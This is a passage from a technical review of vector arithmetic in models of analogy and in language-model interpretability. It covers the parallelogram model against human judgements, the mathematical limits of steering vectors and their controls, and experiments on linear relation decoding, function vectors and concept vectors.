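Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the parallelogram model with people's judgements of how similar two relations are in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*. The model matched those judgements better for some kinds of relation than for others, and they argue that some of its failures come from the geometry of vector spaces. For instance, the cosine between two offsets is the same whichever pair comes first, so the model cannot represent a comparison that works better in one direction than in the other.

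Peterson and colleagues analysed 26,265 human answers and found that word similarity predicts the full range of answers better than the parallelogram does. One of their similarity rules ranks words only by their similarity to the third word in the question, so it ignores the first pair, as Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline does. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with GloVe vectors and a vocabulary of 2.2 million words. Similarity to the third word placed 84 per cent of human answers in the top 0.1 per cent of candidates, compared with 78 per cent for the parallelogram.

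Liu and colleagues do not think this refutes the parallelogram. In their view, a good answer usually resembles the third word as well as having the right relation to it, as "queen" resembles "king", so a similarity rule will predict many good answers without explaining why they are good. The parallelogram looks worst on average rank, but they show that half of that average comes from the 1 per cent of human answers it ranked lowest. Within roughly the first 33 candidates, the parallelogram captured more human answers than similarity did.

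Their main evidence, though, is that people tended to give higher ratings to answers that fit the parallelogram better. They measured fit as the cosine between the two offsets and included similarity to the third word as a separate predictor, which avoided the main flaw in the standard test. When they predicted the gap between the ratings of model and human answers, the standardised coefficient was about 0.2 for fit and about −0.1 for similarity to the third word. But an answer from the right class with the wrong match could still get a high cosine. The relationship is also modest, since the correlation between this cosine and the ratings across individual answers was 0.19, or less than 4 per cent of the variation.

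To test whether the geometry matters, Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit 123,454 analogies built from other word pairs. In the adjusted space, a person's answer ranked first 9.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.8 per cent. This supports the idea that people's sense of a good analogy is related to parallelograms, at least in a space trained to contain them.

GloVe is separate from the language models that supplied the answers, so Liu and colleagues also measured the parallelograms in the activations of four of those models. When words were presented in isolation, parallelogram fit in the activations predicted ratings much less well than fit in GloVe, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09 compared with 0.19. The prediction was weaker still when the words were presented within the analogy. A language model can therefore produce answers that form good parallelograms in GloVe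 without having comparably good ones in its own activations. Only experiments that change those activations can show whether the model uses any parallelograms in them.

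## What adding a vector can and cannot represent

Some limits on steering follow from the arithmetic of adding a vector, so they apply to any model and any trait. The derivations and worked examples without a named source are new illustrations, not findings from the literature.

### Re-pairing the examples changes nothing

Take $N$ honest answers with activations $a_i^+$ and $N$ dishonest ones with activations $a_i^-$. The average offset is

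$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(a_i^+-a_i^-)=\bar a^+-\bar a^-.$$

Shuffling the pairs therefore leaves $v$ unchanged. Fournier and colleagues could measure pairing consistency in word vectors only because they examined each offset separately.

Averaging offsets can hide how much they differ. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the topic of the question (3 for geography, −3 for chemistry) and the second is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. The matched offsets are (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1) for geography and (−3, 1) − (−3, 0) = (0, 1) for chemistry. If we swap the two dishonest answers, the offsets become (6, 1) and (−6, 1). The average is still (0, 1), but the cosine between the two offsets falls from 1 to −0.95. Pairing the data differently therefore changes how well the offsets agree without changing the vector or its effect on the model.

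Many researchers already work without pairs. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made vectors for dozens of traits by taking the difference between the average of responses that showed the trait and the average of responses that did not.

Matched pairs still help, because they balance the content of the two groups. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part for the question's content and a part for the trait. The difference of means is then the trait difference plus the difference in average content. The content difference vanishes if every question appears once on each side. With unmatched random samples of $N$ examples on each side, it has a length of about $S\sqrt{2/N}$, where $S$ is the typical distance between one question's content and the average content. For $N = 50$, that is a fifth of $S$, which could exceed the trait difference. If the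 honest answers were mostly about geography and the dishonest ones mostly about chemistry, more data would not remove the error.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, each made from one prompt in a shared template. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) matches 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait for length, topic and syntax. Any two groups with the same mix of content would work as well, but pairing is the easiest way to get such groups.

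Other ways of making a steering vector do depend on the pairing. One takes the first principal component of the offsets, the direction along which they vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) warns that this direction may differ from the shift between negative and positive examples. In the example above, if the researcher doesn't first subtract the mean, the first principal component is the honesty axis for the matched offsets and the topic axis for the re-paired ones. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one and keeps the individual offsets for later stages. Several positive activations may share the same negative one, so even the average offset can differ from the difference of means.

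### The same step for every input

Steering adds the same quantity $\alpha v$ to every input's activation. For two inputs with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$(h_1+\alpha v)-(h_2+\alpha v)=h_1-h_2.$$

Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer doesn't change their positions relative to one another. If a sincere answer and a lie have nearly the same activation at that layer, they remain just as close after steering. A linear probe's reading at that layer changes by the same amount for every input, so the probe still ranks the inputs in the same order.

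If all later layers were linear, adding the same vector would change the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, by the same amount for every input. Any effect that differs between inputs must come from a later nonlinear step, such as the conversion to probabilities. For example, when a model chooses between two answers, adding 2 to the gap between their logits raises the favoured answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.95 to 0.99.

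This last step can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it. A reversal needs an earlier nonlinear step. Suppose a layer after the addition computes the absolute value of one coordinate, which two simple units can do. Adding 1 raises the output from 3 to 4 when the coordinate is 3, but lowers it from 3 to 2 when the coordinate is −3. The same vector then has opposite effects on different inputs, which is one way the anti-steerable inputs observed in real models could arise.

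For small steps, calculus gives a general formula. The change in the logits for input $x$ is approximately

$$\Delta o(x)\approx \alpha\,J(x)\,v,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ lists how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. The vector is constant, so all the variation between inputs comes from $J(x)$. Braun reaches a related conclusion from experiments: adding one constant is too restrictive to approximate behaviours that a model represents nonlinearly.

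These results apply to a single pass over a fixed text. During generation, steering may change a token, and from then on the steered and unsteered models process different texts.

### Honesty as a product

Let $b$ be +1 if a model believes a proposition and −1 if it disbelieves it. Let $s$ be +1 if the model affirms the proposition and −1 if it denies it. The model is honest when $b$ and $s$ have the same sign, so honesty is their product, $bs$.

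No weighted sum of belief $b$ and assertion $s$ can separate honest cases from dishonest ones. Suppose $w_b b+w_s s+k$ were positive in both honest cases and negative in both dishonest ones. The sums for the honest cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2k$, so $2k$ would have to be positive. The sums for the dishonest cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to $2k$, so it would have to be negative too, which is impossible. A layer that stores only belief and assertion, each along its own direction, therefore has no direction for honesty.

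The usual recipe will nonetheless produce a vector. Suppose that the model believes 90 per cent of the propositions in a data set, and that each one comes with an honest and a dishonest answer. The honest answers have the average $(b,s)=(0.8,\,0.8)$ and the dishonest ones $(0.8,\,-0.8)$, so the difference of means is

$$v=(0,\;1.6).$$

This is a direction for affirming. The two answers in each pair are perfectly matched, since they concern the same proposition and the same belief, but matching cancels only what they share. Affirming remains in the direction because the honest answer affirms the proposition in 90 per cent of the pairs. If the model believed only 10 per cent of the propositions, the same method would give (0, −1.6), a direction for denying.

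The table shows what happens when a researcher adds the vector at strength 1 and the model then affirms or denies according to the sign of $s$.

| Belief | Intended assertion | Before steering | Assertion coordinate after steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Honest | 2.6 | Honest |
| +1 | −1 | Dishonest | 0.6 | Honest |
| −1 | −1 | Honest | 0.6 | Dishonest |
| −1 | +1 | Dishonest | 2.6 | Dishonest |

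In the third row, the model disbelieves a proposition and would have truthfully denied it, but adding the "honesty vector" makes it lie. An average score would not reveal this. If the model was honest half the time about both the propositions it believes and those it disbelieves, steering raises its overall honesty from 50 to 90 per cent on test questions with the same mix, even though its honesty about the propositions it disbelieves falls from 50 per cent to zero.

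A model may, however, have computed the product in an earlier layer. This is not difficult, because $bs=|b+s|-1$ for these values. The network trained on the board game Othello had done something similar, since whether a stone is "mine" depends on the product of its colour and the player whose turn it is. If the layer stores $bs$ as a third coordinate, the same unbalanced data give

$$v=(0,\;1.6,\;2),$$

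whose cosine with pure honesty, (0, 0, 1), is $2/\sqrt{1.6^2+2^2}=0.78$. The vector now contains honesty but also a strong push towards affirming.

With equal numbers of believed and disbelieved propositions, the difference of means is (0, 0, 2), which lies entirely along the honesty coordinate. Without that coordinate, the balanced data would give (0, 0). Balancing the data therefore also tests whether a layer has an honesty direction. If the vector shrinks to the size of sampling noise, the layer probably has none that the method can find. Imbalanced data may also be one reason truth directions can fail on negated statements.

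Even the balanced vector may not make the model honest. If the third coordinate represents an intention that later layers combine with belief to determine what the model asserts, increasing it should make the model assert what it believes. If the coordinate only records whether an already chosen assertion agrees with the belief, increasing it may change the record without changing the assertion. A probe would read the coordinate equally well in both cases.

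In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran an experiment with the same structure as this example. They took vectors meant to reduce sycophancy and tested them on 64 facts, each presented once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. Whether a reply is correct depends on the product of two variables, whether the user is right and whether the model agrees. A vector for correcting errors and a vector for disagreeing should both improve replies to the user who is wrong, but only the vector for disagreeing should worsen replies to the user who is right.

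Luo and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with two automatic scores each. Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the models oppose the user. Three people also rated the models' free-text answers, and their ratings did not fit this pattern. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right, and it hardly changed Qwen's rate in either case. The DeepSeek vector therefore appeared to produce either contradiction or correction, depending on how the researchers measured it.

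### More than one vector for the same behaviour

A vector that works on every input is not necessarily the model's own direction for the trait, since other vectors might work equally well. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) ask whether someone who can read and edit the activations at one layer could recover a unique steering vector from the model's outputs. They count two vectors as equivalent if both produce the same outputs for every prompt at every strength, and they treat multiples of a vector as one direction.

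Their proof uses the approximation $\Delta o\approx\alpha Jv$. Suppose that some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jv_0=0$. Then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv,$$

and $v+v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ gives another equivalent vector, so there are infinitely many.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions: the layers are differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and steering can affect the output at all. The proof also requires the linear approximation and, most importantly, a $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one may affect another. The dimensions alone also don't guarantee that such a vector exists, because a model has far more logits than activation coordinates.

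To estimate how many such vectors exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation in only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B and in 116 to 139 of the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen2.5 3B. But 200 activations can span at most 200 dimensions, so the sample size limited how high these counts could be. A dimension that hardly varies across prompts may also have a large effect when changed. They acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the dimensions with little variation also have little effect.

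They also added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and scored the text with automatic classifiers. The scores differed from those for ordinary steering by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they count as negligible. The logits changed much more. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ moved them 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering had. So although the classifier scores barely changed, the added vector was clearly not one of the $v_0$ in the proof.

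Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ did. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far. Simple geometry predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding that perpendicular vector. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that these models are special in any way.

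Another test compared two steering vectors, the difference of means and a principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors may work despite pointing in broadly opposite directions, but the texts would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence for a weaker claim, that quite different vectors can have similar effects. They compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 960 alternatives, each scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Alternatives with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91 per cent. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer, and the groups of alternatives differed in more than their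 cosine to the original. Still, they suggest that researchers can only roughly identify a trait's direction from behaviour alone. Venkatesh and Kurapath likewise conclude that steering can be useful even if its success doesn't show which direction the model uses.

### Which angles are meaningful

All these comparisons use cosines, and a cosine depends on a choice of geometry. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training does not settle this choice. Just before producing a word, a model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the context and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word, and

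$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big).$$

If we replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the products $\lambda^\top\gamma$ stay the same and so do all the probabilities. But the angles between word vectors can change. Suppose the step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (0, 1). The matrix that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y,\,y)$ leaves the first step unchanged and turns the second into (1, 1). The cosine between the two steps rises from 0 to 0.71, although the model's output is the same.

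Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, that reflects meaning. They require it to make two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary freely of each other, as language and gender can. They call such a rule a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its values on two such concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the options but still leaves one free number per dimension. The simplest choice gives

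$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary.

The rule also links reading a concept to changing it. The direction $\bar\gamma_W$, taken from word pairs such as "king" and "queen", works as a probe on contexts, and $\bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ is the vector to add. Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. With the context "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most probable next word instead of "king". The vector barely changed the choice between "king" and "King", as it should, since gender and capitalisation can vary independently.

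A direction that can be used to detect a concept may not strengthen that concept when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that align with examples of a concept but suppress that concept when a researcher adds them to the outputs.

The perpendicular concepts that Park and colleagues found are weaker evidence for their geometry than they first appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern occurs almost everywhere, including where it should not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* relates this criticism to two ordinary causes: random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can itself produce the pattern.

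The theory also does not cover honesty. Park and colleagues assume that a concept's value can be read from the output word, as male can be read from "king." But an honest engineer and a liar can both write "The bridge is safe," so no pair of outputs distinguishes honesty from lying. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite to pair it with.

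Making a steering vector doesn't require an inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* observes that a difference of means transforms along with the activations when the coordinates change, but cosines may change. In the honesty example, suppose the model stored $bs$ at half the scale and later layers gave it twice the weight. The vector would be (0, 1.6, 1) and would have the same effect, but its cosine with pure honesty would fall from 0.78 to 0.53.

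### Controls for steering

Linzen's baselines for word analogies showed how much of a score survives when a method ignores or reverses the offset. Steering needs similar checks.

| Check on word analogies | Steering control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, with no offset | Unsteered model | The model already behaved this way |
| Opposite offset | Reversed vector | A push either way has the same effect |
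| Offsets between random words | Random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Shuffled pairs | Re-paired examples | Offsets agree only because the two groups differ |

The first two controls are easy to run, and they work best together. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had another model rate their free text from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average rating was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, which is the expected order. For hallucination, both adding and subtracting the vector raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08, so a test that only added the vector would have made it seem to work.

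The random vector is a weaker control than it seems, because in thousands of dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the steering vector. If the steering vector outperforms it, we know that the direction matters, but not that it is the right one. Vectors of equal length may also disturb the model by different amounts, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Raj and Luo and colleagues therefore also matched the vectors by how much they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts.

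Over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, Raj found that steering changed the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors had an average effect near zero under both kinds of matching. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, random vectors achieved 26 per cent of the real vector's effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Raj averaged over attempts to strengthen and to weaken each behaviour, while Luo and colleagues measured the random vectors in one direction only. In Raj's average, a disturbance that always pushes a score the same way would count as a success in one case and a failure in the other, and so largely cancel out.

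As shown earlier, shuffling the pairs does not change the difference of means, so it cannot serve as a control for the vector's effect. It can still test the individual offsets. I found no steering study that re-pairs its examples this way, but my search was not exhaustive.

Two studies use a control that sounds similar. Raj calls it "label-shuffled" and Luo and colleagues call it "sign-randomized". It keeps every pair together but reverses each one with a probability of one half, so the vector becomes

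$$v_{\text{flip}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\varepsilon_i d_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i=\pm1,$$

where $d_i$ is the offset of pair $i$. This scrambles which answer counts as positive and leaves the question of matching untouched.

The flipped vectors average out to zero, but after rescaling to a usable length, a single one can lie close to the real vector. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of its cosine with the real vector is about

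$$A=\frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of }(d_i\cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of }\lVert d_i\rVert^2}},$$

where $u$ is the real vector rescaled to length 1. Using more pairs does not reduce $A$. In their main experiment, a quarter of the 320 flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, which was enough for it to miss the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, and all four had cosines above 0.8.

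If all the offsets were parallel, the formula would give $A = 1$, and every flipped vector would be the real vector or its reverse. The control would therefore be least able to distinguish the real vector from the flipped ones when a single direction fits the data best. The near-zero average effect of Raj's flipped vectors is expected whatever the offsets' alignment, because random signs point a vector against the real one as often as along it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the results.

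Shuffling can affect a difference of means if it happens inside the prompt. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses prompts with ten English words and their Spanish translations, followed by a word to translate. The control prompts contain the same words with the translations reassigned, so that "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The model processes each pair in context and can compute whether the words match before the activations are averaged. A difference of means between the correct and shuffled prompts could therefore contain information about the translation relation.

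## Experiments on relations inside language models

Researchers test whether a model represents relations, and whether those representations affect its answers, by changing activations while the model runs and seeing which answers change. Most of these experiments use relations with a known right answer, such as capitals, antonyms and kinship.

### Facts that a linear map can read

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model starts from an activation $s$ at the end of the name and arrives at a final-layer activation $o$, which it converts into "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie in between. Hernandez and colleagues replaced all of them with one matrix and one added vector:

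$$o \approx \beta W s + b.$$

The estimate of the matrix $W$ is the average Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $s$ over eight examples. The constant $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating how much $o$ changes. The experiments measured faithfulness, which is how often the map gives the same first token as the model for new subjects.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" reports tests of 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. For almost half of the relations, a linear map's top prediction matched the model's more than 60 per cent of the time. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method matched the model more than 6 per cent of the time, although the model correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A model can therefore use a relation that these linear methods largely fail to recover.

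One alternative, the parallelogram, drops the matrix and adds the average offset from subject to answer. It matched the model less often than the full map did. To see why, suppose a musician's activation has one coordinate for an instrument and another for a birthplace. A matrix can keep the instrument and discard the birthplace, but adding a fixed vector leaves the birthplace in the answer.

To check that the model uses what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. If $o'$ is the output for a guitarist, then adding

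$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". (They used an approximate inverse, because the exact one is unstable.) Such edits worked best for the relations that the map also predicted well, with a correlation of 0.84.

Later work suggests that these maps extract properties of the subject rather than relations in Gentner's sense. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the map for one relation to the subjects of another and found that many maps still worked. For example, the maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside had a faithfulness of only about 0.3 on their own relations, but they did about as well on other relations. A map that had captured "inside" would give the wrong colour for the outside of a watermelon.

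In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how faithfully a linear map reproduces a model's answers about a relation, without using the relation itself. In OLMo-3-7B, the map agreed with the model for 87.5 per cent of countries and their capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people and their fathers. To predict such differences, they took the neutral prompt "{} is known for", estimated which words the model was ready to produce about each subject, and noted how high the model's eventual answer ranked among them. This ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations.

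A country's capital is easy to decode because the activation for the country already makes the capital prominent. A person's father is harder to decode because few people are known for their fathers. The number of possible answers also matters. Names are not known for their gender, but the map decodes gender well because there are only two possible answers. Some successes are less impressive than they look. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without identifying the university.

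Gentner pointed out that a relation can always be rewritten as an attribute. For example, "has Paris as its capital" is an attribute of France. Linear reading seems to succeed where the model already represents the relation as an attribute. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found largely linear structure, especially for verb tense, but rephrasing the query had varied effects on what a linear probe could recover.

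### Function vectors

A prompt can also convey a relation by example. After "hot : cold, big : small, clean :", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt doesn't say that the pairs are opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model represents the relation while it does this.

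They examined attention heads because information about the relation has to move from the examples to the final token. For each head, they recorded the average output at the final token over many correct prompts. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that no relation connected the pairs, and replaced that one head's output with the recorded average. If the probability of the correct answer rose, the head carried information about the task. This technique is called activation patching, and the rise, averaged over prompts and tasks, is called the head's average indirect effect.

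GPT-J has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the largest average indirect effects, a set they called $\mathcal{A}$, and summed their average outputs $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ for a task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t}.$$

This sum is the function vector for the task. Adding the antonym vector at the final token of a prompt with no examples makes the model produce an antonym. Across six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy on such prompts from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures include only the words each model got right when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent with it.

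An antonym vector cannot be a parallelogram offset between words. If adding $v$ led from "hot" to "cold" and also from "cold" to "hot", then

$$\text{hot} + v + v = \text{hot},$$

so $v$ would have to be zero. Since one vector does work in both directions, it must cause later layers to look up the antonym. Two other results support this. The vector had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, where little computation remains. They also built a substitute vector that favoured the same 100 output words to the same degree, and its accuracy was 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 for the real one.

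The function vectors themselves sometimes form parallelograms. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

The combined vector should make the model answer "Paris". With this vector, the model was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it was given ten examples and no vector. But when a vector was built the same way to translate the last item into French, the model was right only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent with ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when separate mechanisms select the word and transform it.

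### Concept vectors and changes of format

In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors for a relation changed when they changed the format of the examples. The results in ordinary sentences had made it plausible that these vectors represent a relation independently of how a prompt presents it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the same researchers extended the test to seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, causes and plurals. They presented each relation in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They used four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

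A relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine of 0.90. The antonym vector from a multiple-choice prompt was therefore much closer to other multiple-choice vectors than to the antonym vector from an open-ended prompt.

Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads by a different criterion, using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For every head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for each pair of prompts. They compared this table of cosines with an ideal table that contains 1 wherever two prompts illustrate the same relation, whatever their format, and 0 elsewhere. They scored each head by the rank correlation between the two tables, then summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads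 to get a concept vector.

Activation patching finds heads whose output makes the right answer more likely, even if that output depends heavily on the format. Representational similarity analysis finds heads whose output sorts prompts by relation, even if that output has no effect on the answer. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads, although in similar layers. In every model, the two top-20 lists shared at most four heads. Patching activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones still identified the function-vector heads, not the concept-vector heads.

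Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors as interventions by writing prompts that mixed two tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and trying to steer the model towards one of them. For the query "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama model favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows the results of adding antonym vectors from each format.

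| Source of the antonym vector | Largest rise with the function vector | Rise for "sweet" with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 points | 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French answer, 31 points | 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, 53 points | 35 points |

The multiple-choice function vector mostly reproduced the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as much as those from French prompts did, so the vectors seem to contain a general signal for "foreign language". This example is a single query, but across relations and models the concept vectors also gave more consistent results than the function vectors when the format changed.

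But concept vectors had smaller effects overall and hardly worked without examples in the prompt. In the 2025 experiments, the antonym function vector succeeded without examples 50 per cent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58 per cent in the 70-billion one, compared with 14 and 2 per cent for the concept vector. Concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect in the earlier experiments, even on mixed prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one already in the prompt. They leave open whether the concept-vector heads detect a relation for other heads to act on or are a redundant backup.

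Whether a vector is made by subtraction matters a great deal for steering. A function vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so it includes whatever all the prompts have in common, including their format. Suppose it is the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. Two different relations in the same format then have a cosine of 9/10, and the same relation in two formats has a cosine of 1/10. Opiełka and colleagues observed values close to these, yet in this example the relation part is identical in every format. Subtracting one relation's vector from another's within the same format would cancel the format part and leave a difference that transfers perfectly to other formats.

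Contrastive activation addition subtracts activations on negative examples from activations on positive examples in the same format, which should cancel any part that depends only on the format. Near-perpendicular function vectors therefore don't imply that trait vectors will differ as much between prompt types, and that difference has to be measured separately. Subtraction would fail if the part representing the relation also changed with the format. Comparing whole vectors can't show whether that part changes or only the format part does.

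The 2025 experiments found no stable direction for the relations "previous" and "next". Opiełka and colleagues tested these with familiar sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday, and with artificial rows in which the model had to find the item before or after an asterisk. The best head scored 0.16 for these relations, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. Yet the 70-billion-parameter model was right 98 per cent of the time on familiar sequences and 62 per cent on artificial rows, which shows that accurate answers do not require a shared direction.

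Opiełka and colleagues connect the missing direction to poor generalisation. In one puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd", and the model has to change "ghi" in the same way. The model solved 35 per cent of the puzzles about "next" with the ordinary alphabet, 10 per cent at the mildest level of shuffling, and none at the two most severe levels. This is suggestive, but the shuffled puzzles are also harder in other ways. The two kinds of "next" task also differ more than English and French antonym questions do, since the ordinary alphabet requires a memorised list and a shuffled one requires a search through the prompt. They acknowledge that they looked only for linear representations, so the models could represent "next" in some other form.

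### Where analogies fail

In the 2025 experiments, models sometimes had the correct concept vector but still gave a wrong answer. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) investigated such failures in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, using questions like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Lee, Song and colleagues kept a question only if the model could complete both "The author of *Persuasion* is" and "The author of *1984* is". Otherwise, a wrong answer might only mean that the model hadn't learned who wrote *1984*. They also removed relations that have several answers or change over time.

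A correct answer might come from a shortcut, because the model can link *1984* to Orwell without using the first pair. To rule this out, the researchers ran each question again without "Jane Austen", and once more without the whole first pair. They discarded the question if the model still answered "George Orwell". Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline had revealed the same shortcut in word vectors, but it estimated the share of affected questions instead of removing them. The researchers then sampled 500 correct and 500 incorrect cases from the remaining questions.

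The researchers first blocked the final token from attending to particular words. Blocking the first item, *Persuasion*, made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers changed many answers. To see what the activations at these words contained, the researchers inserted them into another prompt. This prompt listed pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ended with "*Persuasion* is to" followed by the activation from "Jane Austen". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present.

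Facts about the individual items were present in both correct and incorrect cases, but the relation was present much less often in the incorrect ones. This agrees with Gentner's view that success depends on relations rather than attributes. However, the second prompt contains the other half of the pair, so the model could infer the relation from *Persuasion* and Jane Austen instead of reading it from the activation. Part of the gap might then reflect relations that are harder to name.

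The repair experiments avoid this problem. Lee, Song and colleagues took questions about authors, composers and official languages that the models had answered wrongly, and replaced the first pair in each with one from a successful question about the same relation. This corrected 38.4 per cent of the errors in Gemma-7B, 35.6 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 32.3 per cent in Llama-2-13B. The relation and the third item were unchanged, so the models could apply the relation in these cases but had not extracted it from the original pair. If a model had abstracted the relation between author and book, its answer would not depend on which pair was used as the example.

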